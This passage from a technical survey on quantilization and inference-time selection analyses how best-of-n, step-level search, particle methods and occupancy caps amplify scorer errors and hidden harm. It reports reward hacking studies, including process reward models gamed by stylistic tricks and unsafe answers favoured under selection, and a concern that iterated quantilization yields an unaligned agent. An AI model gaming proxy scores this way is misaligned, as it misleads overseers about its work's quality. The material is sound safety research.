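Let $\varepsilon$ be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the base policy's answers, and let $R$ be the limit on the probability ratio. If we treat the squared error as a hidden cost, the cost bound limits its average on the returned answers to $R\varepsilon^2$. The average error is therefore at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{R}$. Best-of-4 can at most double $\varepsilon$, and best-of-8,192 can multiply it by about 90. With four candidates at each of 20 steps, the multiplier can reach about a million, so even a low average error on the base policy's answers gives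 no useful guarantee about the answers that the search returns.

The same term appears in the paper's own bound. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the best achievable reward is at most about

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n},$$

where $C$ measures how rare good answers are under the base policy. Drawing more answers makes a good one more likely to appear, but it also finds more of the scorer's mistakes. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the sum is smallest at around $n = 160$. The paper also constructs problems where the shortfall really does grow with $\sqrt{n}$.

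Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, separated the two factors more cleanly by changing only the scorer. They drew 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model for each of 714 harmful prompts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, removed the answers it judged unsafe, a reward model ranked the rest, and a second classifier judged whether the top answer was safe. With the reward model Beaver as the ranker, the share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. When they replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the same answers and filter, the share fell to 6.8%.

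Best-of-256 can multiply an answer's probability by up to 256, but in this experiment the chance of an unsafe answer rose by a factor of only about 1.5 with one ranker and fell with the other. The limit is the worst a badly matched scorer could do, and it shouldn't serve as a forecast. But the unsafe share among the candidates is also a poor guide to the unsafe share after selection. In a toy case from Wachi and colleagues, 39% of answers are safe, 1% are unsafe but pass the filter, and the filter rejects the rest. The reward model's errors vary much more for the unsafe answers, so with enough draws one of these usually ranks first. Their share of selections rises from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192.

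### Process rewards in step-by-step search

Wachi and colleagues' theory requires independent draws of complete answers, so it doesn't cover search over steps. They suspect that adaptive search amplifies a filter's errors more strongly, but they haven't tested this.

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with plain repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter models. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one returned solution is correct. On GSM8K, beam search with a process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points when each method returned one solution per problem. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions. Repeated sampling also used far less computation,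 because beam search drew eight candidates for every partial solution it kept.

Yu and colleagues also examined why searches guided by a value model failed. A value model estimates the chance that a partial solution leads to a correct answer. In 77% to 89% of failures, the search generated a workable partial solution at some step but discarded every workable one. The problem was worse when the value model had been trained on fewer relevant problems. On the hardest MATH problems, the search's coverage with 32 solutions was 24 points below that of repeated sampling, and 33 points below when the training data contained no problems of that difficulty.

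Coverage overstates how well repeated sampling works in practice, because someone still has to pick the correct solution out of the 32. But it does show directly how much a step-level search discards.

Joo and Klabjan (2026) give a theory of this failure in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They call a partial solution viable if it can still lead to the correct answer, and they model each partial solution's score as its true value plus a limited bias and random noise. Choosing the highest score therefore favours candidates whose errors inflate their scores. Adding candidates makes it more likely that at least one is viable, but also that a non-viable one scores too high. If the model rarely proposes viable steps, extra candidates may not help.

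A search that follows a single partial solution can't recover once that solution stops being viable, so its chance of success is the product of its chances of surviving each step. If every step has at least a 2% chance of losing the last viable solution, at least 33% of 20-step searches fail. Beam search tolerates more errors because it keeps the top $w$ candidates, so it fails only when $w$ hopeless candidates outrank every viable one. Joo and Klabjan find that this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

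This is a different kind of compounding from the growth of the probability ratio. The ratio grows even if the scorer is perfect. A noisy scorer can make a search fail at its task without any hidden harm. The two kinds of compounding coincide when the scorer's errors consistently favour one kind of step.

There is evidence that process reward models have such consistent errors. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained models on feedback from process reward models. Their process scores became nearly perfect while their accuracy stagnated, and the paper attributes 43% of the reward gains to stylistic tricks. One process reward model encouraged text that avoided errors by containing almost no content. These results come from training, but a step-level search optimizes the same kind of score, so it would presumably find some of the same tricks.

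### Can checking each step reduce harm?

A defender of process rewards can reply that the arithmetic leaves out the purpose of step-level checks, which is to catch forbidden shortcuts that reach the right answer and so pass a check of the final answer alone. If the verifier ranks harmful steps low, selection makes them rarer, and a large probability ratio then means only that the system takes good steps much more often than its base policy does.

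This is a fair reply, and there is evidence for it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to write explanations that an exact checker could grade. After 150 training steps on the exact reward, the true score rose from 0.73 to an average of 0.87 over two runs. The same training with one degraded checker left the true score at 0.71, mostly because that checker gave no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) finds that finer-grained scores, repeated evaluation and separate criteria improve a verifier, and that a better verifier improves best-of-n selection among long agent runs.

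The reply holds better for some tasks than for others. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) cites a finding that step-level reward models judge logic better in mathematical language than in ordinary descriptions. A proof checker can confirm that a step follows from the one before. It's much harder to check whether an agent's requests for more computer access are sound, because each may be reasonable on its own.

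A designer can keep much of the benefit with far less selection by using the step-level checker to veto steps instead of ranking them. Suppose the checker rejects the worst 2% of proposals at each step and the system draws again after each rejection. No step becomes more than $1/0.98$ times as likely, so a harmful 20-step sequence that the checker misses becomes at most 1.5 times as likely. Ranking four candidates at each step could make it up to a trillion times as likely. If the checker rejects half of the proposals, the limit for vetoing rises to about a million, so the system should stop and ask a person after a few rejections in a row.

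### Rules for limiting selection

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that more attempts in a retry loop can't compensate for a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and its checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Then 69% of accepted answers are right, however many attempts the loop allows. If the model is right 1% of the time, 17% of accepted answers are right. Stroebl and colleagues also find that the best number of attempts is often below 10 when wrong answers are penalized.

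The best $n$ can be small even for a good scorer. Suppose a scorer ranks answers perfectly, except that its top 1% are worthless, and that any other answer's true value equals its percentile. The selected answer's average true value is 0.49 with one draw, peaks at 0.81 with nine or ten, and falls to 0.36 with 100, which is worse than not selecting at all.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes a method called HedgeTune for finding this peak. It uses a theorem that, for best-of-n and similar rules, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction as selection grows or has a single turning point. The developer collects a sample of answers with both proxy scores and trusted scores, and HedgeTune solves for the value of $n$ where the average trusted score stops rising. The paper also describes two gentler ways to select:

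- Soft best-of-n draws $n$ answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the score. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is uniform, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n.
- Best-of-Poisson runs best-of-n with a random number of draws, namely one plus a Poisson-distributed number with mean $\mu$. It closely approximates the policy that gets the most proxy reward for a given KL divergence.

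In the paper's synthetic test, the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen $\lambda$ still gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 draws onwards. In a test with trained proxies and a gold reward model, hedging avoided the decline wherever one occurred. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the proxy.

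HedgeTune requires trusted scores and maximizes an average. A calibration sample of a few thousand answers almost certainly contains no one-in-a-billion disaster, so such disasters don't affect the chosen $n$.

The pessimistic rule from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* limits selection by an amount that doesn't depend on the number of draws. It gives each answer a weight of $(r - \lambda)/\beta$, or zero if that is negative, and sets $\lambda$ so that the average weight is 1. It then picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose five answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rule picks the best answer 80% of the time and the second-best 20% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, it can pick any of the five, and it picks the best one 35% of the time.

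If scores lie between 0 and 1, $\lambda$ can't be below $-\beta$, since every weight would then exceed 1. The largest possible weight is therefore $1 + 1/\beta$. An answer's weight is also its probability ratio, so the rule restores the cost bound for any number of draws.

| Rule, with scores between 0 and 1 | Limit on the ratio | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $n$ | 100 at $n = 100$ |
| Best-of-Poisson | $\mu + 1$ | 100 at $\mu = 99$ |
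| Soft best-of-n | $ne^{\lambda}/(e^{\lambda} + n - 1)$ | 6.9 at $n = 100$, $\lambda = 2$ |
| Pessimistic rule | $1 + 1/\beta$ | 11 at $\beta = 0.1$ |

The pessimistic rule can do worse than ordinary best-of-n when the scorer is good. Wachi and colleagues applied a version of the rule after their safety filter. With Skywork as the ranker, it picked unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-256. The GSM8K results show the same pattern for the two largest reward models, though those differences are within the margin of error. The GSM8K comparison also gives the pessimistic rule an advantage, because the researchers chose the best $\beta$ for each case but left $n$ fixed at 8,192.

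Joo and Klabjan propose that beam search keep partial solutions that differ from one another. Their maximin rule subtracts a penalty for similarity from each group's total score. The penalty represents the worst error that a smoothly varying scorer could make on the group. If the penalty for one partial solution is $B$, adding an exact copy raises it by another $B$, while adding an unrelated solution raises it by only $0.41B$. The rule improved guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the alternatives in 14 of 16 settings. It makes a search less sensitive to the scorer's mistakes but leaves the limit of $wm^T$ unchanged, because the search draws as many candidates as before.

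The limits in the last table are for one choice among complete answers. If a system applies one of these rules at each of $T$ steps, the limit for the whole sequence is the single-choice limit raised to the power $T$. As with rounds of training, a total factor of 100 allows only six choices between two candidates, so over 20 steps the system must take the first draw at the other 14. Using the pessimistic rule at all 20 steps within the same total would require a $\beta$ of about 3.9, and no candidate could then become more than 1.26 times as likely at any step.

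## Carrying out a single whole-plan selection one step at a time

An agent can act one step at a time and still make only one selection. The whole-trajectory agent in the three-choice example did this by taking each choice with a probability equal to its share of the sequences that passed the original cut. A long task has too many sequences to list, but a general rule gives the same probabilities using only the base policy and the chance of passing the cut from each point.

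### The rule and its proof

Before the episode starts, the designer sets a threshold, which is the total proxy score that the base policy reaches in a fraction $q$ of episodes. An episode succeeds if it reaches the threshold. Let $V(h)$ be the chance of success if the base policy carries on from history $h$, and let $V(h,a)$ be the same chance just after action $a$. The agent then chooses each action with probability

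$$Q(a\mid h) = P(a\mid h)\,\frac{V(h,a)}{V(h)}.$$

If the base policy takes an action 20% of the time, and the action raises the chance of success from 10% to 25%, the agent takes it 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, $Q(a\mid h)$ is the share of the base policy's successful episodes passing through $h$ that continue with $a$. The probabilities add up to 1 because $V(h)$ is the average of $V(h,a)$ over actions drawn from the base policy.

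For the proof, suppose that the world responds predictably, so that only the agent's actions change the chance of success. The chance after one action is then the chance before the next, and the ratios cancel:

$$\frac{Q(\tau)}{P(\tau)} = \frac{V(h_2)}{V(h_1)}\times\frac{V(h_3)}{V(h_2)}\times\cdots\times\frac{V(h_{T+1})}{V(h_T)} = \frac{V(h_{T+1})}{V(h_1)}.$$

The chance of success is $q$ at the start and either 1 or 0 at the end. The product is therefore $1/q$ for a successful episode and 0 for a failed one, however many steps the episode has. The table shows one successful episode at $q = 0.1$.

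| Action | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Ratio | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 25% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | 0.8 | 2 |
| Third | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 5 |
| Fourth | 50% | 100% | 2 | 10 |

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, state the same rule for any non-negative reward in place of success or failure.

The threshold must stay at the same score throughout, such as a profit of 5,000 dollars. If the agent resets it partway, it starts a new selection with its own factor of $1/q$, as the re-planning agent did.

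### When luck affects the outcome

In a live environment, luck also changes the chance of success, and the ratios no longer cancel. Suppose a trader's mornings are equally likely to go well or badly, whatever the trader does. After a good morning, ordinary trading reaches the threshold 20% of the time. After a bad morning, only a huge gamble can reach it. The gamble pays off half the time, and the trader takes it after one bad morning in 1,000. The overall chance of success is about 10%, so a single selection should make nothing more than about 10 times as likely.

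After a bad morning, the chance of success is 0.05%, and gambling raises it to 50%. The rule therefore makes the gamble 1,000 times as likely, so the agent gambles after every bad morning, or on half of all days. The trader gambles on one day in 2,000, and the cap would allow the agent to gamble on one day in 200.

Most of the trader's successful days began with good luck, which the agent can't arrange. Only one successful day in 400 began badly, but the agent has a bad morning on half of its days, and it then copies what the trader did on those rare days of recovery.

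One fix is to select once among complete policies instead. This restores the $1/q$ limit, because a policy's average score doesn't depend on how the day turns out. But it requires simulating the world's possible responses to each policy.

A repair that takes less computation is for the agent to keep a running product of its actual probability ratios. Whenever the rule could push the product above $1/q$, the agent draws that action from the base policy instead. The product then stays within the limit whatever happens in the environment, and the trading agent gambles after 1 in 1,000 bad mornings, the same rate as the trader. The agent also needs this default when bad luck makes the threshold unreachable, because the rule then divides zero by zero.

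### Three ways to apply the rule

The simplest procedure is a retry loop that draws complete plans from the base policy until one reaches the threshold. It needs no estimates along the way, and it suits tasks where the agent can work out the consequences in advance, such as writing a program.

The designer can instead train a model to predict the chance of success. To get training data, the designer runs the base policy many times and labels every partial episode 1 if the full episode succeeded and 0 if it didn't. The agent then draws candidate actions from the base policy and accepts each with a probability proportional to its predicted chance of success.

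Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, compare how much sampling these two procedures need. When sampling complete plans, the amount grows with the largest probability ratio of a complete plan. When sampling one action at a time, it grows with the number of steps times the largest probability ratio of a single action. If each of 100 actions has to double the chance of success, the first procedure needs around $2^{100}$ complete plans and the second needs only a few hundred actions.

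This saving is of limited use to a quantilizer, which needs only ten complete plans on average at $q = 0.1$. Learned estimates save an enormous amount of computation only when $1/q$ is also enormous, and the cost bound is then too loose to rule anything out. A better reason to learn the estimates is that they let the agent respond to events without simulating the rest of the episode at every step.

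A third procedure is sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical method that keeps $N$ partial plans, called particles, and repeats three operations:

1. Extend each particle by one action drawn from the base policy.
2. Weight each particle by its estimated chance of success after the action, divided by the chance before it.
3. Draw $N$ new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so that promising plans multiply and others disappear.

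At the end, the agent carries out one of the surviving plans. Resampling copies partial plans together with the situations they have reached, so it works for text and in simulators but not in the real world.

Golowich and colleagues bound the total variation distance between the result's distribution and the intended one. With exact estimates, the distance is at most $T\sqrt{C/N}$, where $C$ is the largest ratio for a single action. For 100 steps and $C = 2$, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 takes 2 million particles. If an agent's distribution is within $\delta$ of the intended one, its probability of causing a disaster is at most $1/q$ times the base policy's, plus $\delta$. Guaranteeing a $\delta$ of one in a million with this bound would take $2\times10^{16}$ particles. They also prove that the error falls much faster for a version that sometimes discards the result and restarts,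 provided the estimates are close to the truth everywhere.

If the estimates are badly wrong, the limit on the ratio is $N^T$, the same as for choosing the best of $N$ candidates at every step. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a milder failure, in which overconfident early scores make the particles converge too soon. It proposes adjusting the resampling according to how varied the particles still are.

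Golowich and colleagues found that 32 particles beat best-of-32 on most problems in the mathematics benchmark Math500. But estimates further from the truth often coincided with higher accuracy. Good task results are therefore poor evidence that a sampler produces the distribution its designer intended.

### Versions for language models

Text generation suits the rule because adding a given token to a text always produces the same result. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) apply the particle method to text generation in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. They learn twist functions, which estimate the average final value of a partial text if the base model finishes it. If a finished text's value is 1 when it scores above a threshold and 0 when it scores below, the method approximates a quantilizer.

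They tested it on a small story-writing model, where success meant a story that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by drawing complete stories can take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Resampling with learned twists eventually gave nearly exact samples, and using the twists to choose each token did so with far fewer particles. The same calculations estimate how often the base model succeeds by itself, so an auditor could use them to estimate the rate of rare harm that the cost bound multiplies.

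Korbak and colleagues interpret KL-regularized training as a soft version of this selection. They treat training as Bayesian inference over whole outputs, with the base policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence for an output with reward $r$. A quantilizer instead uses evidence of 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. To sample the soft version token by token, we replace $V(h)$ with the base policy's average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all possible endings of the output. The ratios cancel as before, so the earlier limit of $e^{1/\beta}$ for rewards between 0 and 1 holds for outputs of any length. Korbak and colleagues also separate choosing a target distribution from sampling it. A poor sampler can produce the wrong behaviour even when the target $q$ is sensible.

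*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method close to the soft version. A separate network, the prefix scorer, estimates the average final reward $W$ of a partial response. The system then picks each token with probability proportional to $P(a\mid h)\,e^{\lambda W(h,a)}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance.

Controlled decoding uses the exponential of the average reward, whereas the whole-output rule uses the average of the exponential of the reward. Suppose one token leads to a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, another always leads to 0.5, and $\lambda = 5$. Controlled decoding treats the two tokens alike, while the whole-output rule with $1/\beta = 5$ favours the first by about six to one.

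With an exact scorer, the ratios in controlled decoding don't compound either. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $e^{\lambda W}$ over the next token is at least $e^{\lambda W(h)}$, so each token's ratio is at most $e^{\lambda(W(h,a)-W(h))}$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the product of these bounds over a whole response is at most $e^{\lambda}$.

Mudgal and colleagues also offer a blockwise version, which does compound because it applies best-of-n to each block of tokens in turn, using the prefix scorer to choose among the candidates. When the reward was response length, six candidates per block gave about the same length and estimated KL divergence as best-of-50 over complete responses. But over four blocks, six candidates per block allow a response's probability to rise by a factor of up to $6^4 = 1{,}296$, compared with 50 for best-of-50. In tests of helpfulness and harmlessness,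 shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between improvement and divergence, as expected when selection happens more often.

### Errors in the success estimates

Suppose the model overestimates the chance of success by 5% after one kind of action and is otherwise exact. An episode that takes such an action at each of 100 steps can become about 131 ($1.05^{100}$) times as likely as it should be. This raises the limit on the ratio for a 0.1-quantilizer from 10 to about 1,315.

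The factor is close to 131 only if the overrated actions are rare. If the exact rule would choose the overrated action half the time, the factor is about 11, because boosting that action also raises the total by which the agent divides. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse an example of this kind, in which the base policy writes a, b and c equally often, a text succeeds if it contains no c, and the model slightly overrates any text that ends with an a.

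An overestimate of 5% everywhere would cancel out. More generally, Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors don't grow with length if the estimates are consistent, meaning that each one equals the base policy's average of the estimates one step later. With consistent estimates within 5% of the truth, the ratio is at most about $1.1/q$ at any horizon. Training a model to predict the outcome of each partial episode separately does not ensure that its estimates are consistent.

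Without consistency, the error per step has to shrink as the horizon $T$ grows. A 1% error at each step compounds to a factor of about 2.7 over 100 steps. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, find that computation scales similarly. If successive estimates disagree by no more than about $1/T$, the computation the particle method needs grows polynomially with $T$. Without guidance along the way, the computation needed can grow exponentially.

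Backtracking can correct many of these errors. Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm called VGB, which adds a step $a$ to the partial output $h$ with probability proportional to $P(a\mid h)\,\hat V(h,a)$ and deletes the latest step with probability proportional to $\hat V(h)$, where $\hat V$ is the estimate. If a partial output has a better estimate than its continuations, the algorithm tends to delete its last step. If the final scores are exact and every estimate is within a constant factor of the truth, the finished outputs approach the intended distribution, however long they are.

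VGB takes roughly $T^3$ steps of computation for each finished output, or about a million for 100 steps, ignoring constants. The computation grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$, so a distance of one in a million is feasible. In a test of the a, b and c task with trained estimates, VGB came closer to the intended distribution than the step-by-step rule did, and its advantage grew with length. Like resampling, VGB works only while the agent is planning.

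The running product described earlier also limits the damage from wrong estimates. The agent computes it from the probabilities it actually uses, so an overrated action counts toward the limit of $1/q$ like any other. Overrating an action loses the agent some proxy score, but the cost bound still holds.

### Tasks that the base policy almost never finishes

Estimates are hardest to learn when success is very rare. If the base policy finishes a task once in a billion attempts, 10,000 training episodes will almost certainly contain no success, so every label will be 0 and the model will have nothing to learn from. Rewarding partial progress would give it something to predict, but the agent would then be selecting for the designer's measure of progress.

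Accurate estimates wouldn't restore the guarantee either, because conditioning on an unlikely success is a strong form of selection, as in the Lego example. If the task must be finished, the designer needs a more capable base policy, such as one trained on demonstrations of that task.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can rely on estimates that are accurate only on average over the base policy's episodes. The estimates must be accurate on the episodes that the selection favours, which may be a tiny share of the training data.

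### Imitating the best demonstrations

Carey's imitation networks learn the rule without estimating the chance of success. In the top fraction of demonstrations, each action follows a given history as often as the rule requires, so a network that imitates those demonstrations learns $Q(a\mid h)$ directly.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy score | True score | What the proxy maximizer did | Episodes in the top 1% |
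|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car between two hills | 901 | How far right the car is | Loses a point per time step | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 9 |
| Hopping robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Duration plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over | 38 |
| Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 4 |

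Carey ran five copies of each quantilizer. For the car and the robot, the proxy score rose as $q$ fell, as it should. For pinball, the score showed no clear trend, so the networks probably failed to reproduce the games they were imitating; at $q = 0.01$ they had only about four games to learn from.

Only the hopping robot clearly benefited from quantilizing, perhaps because its proxy tracked the true score within the range of human behavior. In the human demonstrations, leaning further forward was associated with a better true score. Extreme leaning made the robot fall, but selecting among human attempts could favor leaning forward without going that far.

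Imitation also becomes less accurate over long episodes. Rohatgi and colleagues list imitation learning among the fields where long horizons tend to amplify errors. Suppose a network makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and a mistake leads to situations that no demonstration covers, so that it stays off course until the end. A mistake at step $t$ spoils $T - t + 1$ steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

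$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With one mistake per 10,000 steps, an episode of 100 steps has about 0.5 spoiled steps on average, and an episode of 1,000 has about 48, nearly a hundred times as many. The cost bound doesn't cover the spoiled steps, because the network may do things there that no demonstrator would do.

Keeping only the best demonstrations can make this worse, since they contain fewer mistakes and so fewer examples of recovery. If the demonstrators also show how to recover, and each mistake spoils only five steps, the average number of spoiled steps in 1,000 falls from 48 to about 0.5.

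## Limiting how often the agent reaches each state

A designer can limit how much time the agent spends in each state, instead of limiting how likely each action or trajectory becomes. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed this idea in 2018 and called it quantilal control. Its bound on the hidden cost doesn't loosen as the agent makes more decisions, provided that cost depends only on the agent's current state.

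The setting is a finite Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step. It has a finite number of states and actions and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

A discount factor $\lambda$ makes later steps count for less. With $\lambda = 0.99$, each step counts 1% less than the one before. A state's occupancy is its share of this discounted time. Let $Z_P(s)$ be the occupancy of state $s$ under the base policy and $Z_Q(s)$ its occupancy under the agent.

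### A game against an adversary

The agent earns a reward $r(s)$ in each state, which serves as the proxy score. The hidden cost is a penalty $C(s)$ in each state. The designer knows only that the penalty is never negative and that the base policy's expected penalty, $\sum_s Z_P(s)\,C(s)$, is at most 1. Setting this bound to 1 just fixes the unit of penalty. A weight $\eta$ converts penalties into rewards, so $\eta$ is an upper bound on the base policy's expected hidden cost, measured in reward.

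The agent chooses a policy, and then an adversary who knows that policy chooses the penalties. The agent maximizes its reward minus $\eta$ times the penalty, assuming the adversary does its worst. The reasoning is the same as in Carey's proof for a single decision, with states in place of options. The adversary does the most damage by setting $C(s) = 1/Z_P(s)$ in the state with the largest ratio $Z_Q(s)/Z_P(s)$ and zero everywhere else, which makes the agent's expected penalty equal to that ratio. If the agent ever visits a state the base policy never visits, the penalty can be arbitrarily large.

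The agent should therefore maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z_Q}[r] - \eta\,\max_s \frac{Z_Q(s)}{Z_P(s)}.$$

A policy that does this is quantilal. A designer can also cap the ratio at $M$ and maximize reward subject to that cap. The agent's average hidden cost is then at most $M$ times the base policy's. This bound extends Taylor's result for independent games to decisions that affect one another.

The cap applies to how often the agent reaches each state relative to the base policy, so it doesn't grow with the number of unusual actions. An action that the base policy rarely takes counts toward the cap only if it makes the agent spend more time in states that the base policy rarely visits. If the action leads to states that the base policy often visits, the agent can repeat it at every step. The agent's total harm can still grow the longer it runs, but so can the base policy's, and the ratio of the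 agent's harm to the base policy's stays at or below $M$.

Limiting how often the agent reaches each state is a looser restriction than limiting the probability of each trajectory. If no trajectory is more than $M$ times as likely as under the base policy, then no state can take up more than $M$ times as much of the agent's time as it would under that policy, but the reverse doesn't hold. An agent with an occupancy cap of 10 therefore gets at least as much expected reward as a whole-trajectory quantilizer with $q = 0.1$, but the cap protects against fewer kinds of harm.

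### A boiler with four pressure levels

Suppose an agent controls a boiler with pressure levels 0 to 3. At each step it either releases all the pressure, which returns the boiler to 0, or raises the pressure by one level, to a maximum of 3. The reward equals the level, because higher pressure produces more power. Level 3 is dangerous, but the reward doesn't reflect this.

The base policy is a cautious human operator who raises the pressure at about 10.1% of steps, whatever the level. Starting at level 0 with $\lambda = 0.99$, this operator spends 0.1% of discounted time at level 3. We compare per-step quantilization at $q = 0.1$ with the best policy under an occupancy cap of 10.

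| | Human operator | Occupancy cap of 10 | Per-step, $q = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of raising at level 0 | 10.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of raising at level 1 | 10.1% | 20.3% | 100% |
| Chance of raising at levels 2 and 3 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 100% |
| Time at level 0 | 90% | 45.2% | 1.0% |
| Time at level 1 | 9% | 44.8% | 1.0% |
| Time at level 2 | 0.9% | 9% | 1.0% |
| Time at level 3 | 0.1% | 1% | 97% |
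| Average reward | 0.11 | 0.66 | 2.94 |
| Largest occupancy ratio | 1 | 10 | 970 |

The per-step agent always raises the pressure, because raising fills the whole top tenth of the operator's choices. It reaches level 3 after three steps and stays there, even though every action it takes is one the operator takes about a tenth of the time. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, an introduction to Kosoy's research, worries about this kind of outcome. The commenter considers a quantilizer safe when it amounts to a slightly lucky imitation of a human, but thinks iterating quantilization steps could produce an unaligned agent that pursues its own purposes through human-like behaviour.

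The capped agent earns about six times the operator's reward and spends 1% of its time at level 3. If the hidden cost is 1,000 at level 3 and zero elsewhere, the average cost is 1 for the operator, 10 for the capped agent and 970 for the per-step agent.

The capped agent still behaves very unusually. It often alternates between raising the pressure from 0 to 1 and releasing it, which the operator seldom does. A 100-step run that alternates throughout is about $10^{47}$ times as likely under this agent as under the operator. A bound based on trajectories would be useless for such an agent, but the occupancy bound is 10 regardless of the number of steps.

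An agent that could place itself in any state would do better still. It would apply the ordinary top-fraction rule to the operator's time. The best tenth of that time consists of exactly levels 1, 2 and 3, so the agent would spend 90% of its time at level 1, 9% at level 2 and 1% at level 3, for an average reward of 1.11. No policy can achieve those shares, because the boiler has to pass through level 0 after each release. Quantilal control finds the best shares that a policy can achieve.

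### Choosing a weight or a cap

Fixing the weight $\eta$ and fixing the cap $M$ are nearly equivalent in theory, but a designer can find them quite different to work with. In the boiler example, the largest ratio jumps as the weight changes.

| Weight $\eta$ | Largest occupancy ratio | Time at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.111 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Between 0.016 and 0.111 | 5.2 | 0.5% |
| Between 0.002 and 0.016 | 35 | 3.5% |
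| Below 0.002 | 970 | 97% |

No weight makes the policy with a ratio of 10 uniquely optimal, because at the boundary weight near 0.016, every ratio from 5.2 to 35 gives the same value. A designer who knows roughly how much hidden harm the base policy does should set the weight to that amount, since the objective then gives a guaranteed minimum for reward minus hidden cost. If the designer has only a limit on acceptable risk, they should set the cap instead.

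For problems with too many states to list, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a related penalty on occupancy in deep reinforcement learning. However, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) caution in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* that keeping an agent near a trusted reference often reduces its performance.

### What a quantilal policy looks like

Any quantilal policy that uses its history can be replaced by a Markov policy, which depends only on the state and the step number. Suppose that, in state $s$ at step $n$, the Markov policy takes each action as often as the original policy does on average over all the histories that lead to $s$ at step $n$. Both policies start from the same distribution over states. If they have the same distribution at one step, they also have it at the next, because in every state they take each action equally often.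 The two policies therefore have the same occupancies and the same objective value.

With a constant discount factor, we can also average over the step number, weighting each step by the discounted time spent in $s$ at that step. This gives a stationary policy, which chooses actions in a given state with the same probabilities at every step. The boiler policy in the table is stationary.

A quantilal policy resembles an ordinary optimal policy in these respects, but it generally has to randomize, while an optimal policy can always be deterministic. Under a cap of 10, the best boiler policy that always does the same thing at the same level alternates between levels 0 and 1, for an average reward of 0.50. If it also raised the pressure every time at level 1, the boiler would spend a third of its time at level 2, which is 37 times the operator's share. Raising the pressure at level 1 only a fifth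 of the time increases the reward to 0.66 and stays within the cap.

Kosoy also proved that when the base policy is stationary, the best guaranteed value converges as $\lambda$ approaches 1. A designer who cares about the distant future can therefore discount very lightly without making that value unstable.

### Computing the policy

We can find a quantilal policy by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Kosoy's first algorithm approximated the policy to any desired precision. It used linear programming to calculate the best guaranteed value, then searched for how much probability each action could be forced to have without lowering that value. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) finds an exact policy with a single linear program, which solves for the time spent on each combination of state and action. The policy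 can be calculated directly from those times.

Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time in which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Let $\zeta(s)$ be the chance of starting in $s$, and $T(s\mid t,a)$ the chance of moving to $s$ after action $a$ in state $t$. The program maximizes a number $v$, the guaranteed value, subject to these constraints:

- Every $\phi(s,a)$ is at least zero, and together they add up to 1.
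- Time flows consistently between states: $\sum_a \phi(s,a) = (1-\lambda)\,\zeta(s) + \lambda\sum_{t,a} T(s\mid t,a)\,\phi(t,a)$ for every state $s$.
- If the base policy never visits $s$, then $\phi(s,a) = 0$ for every action.
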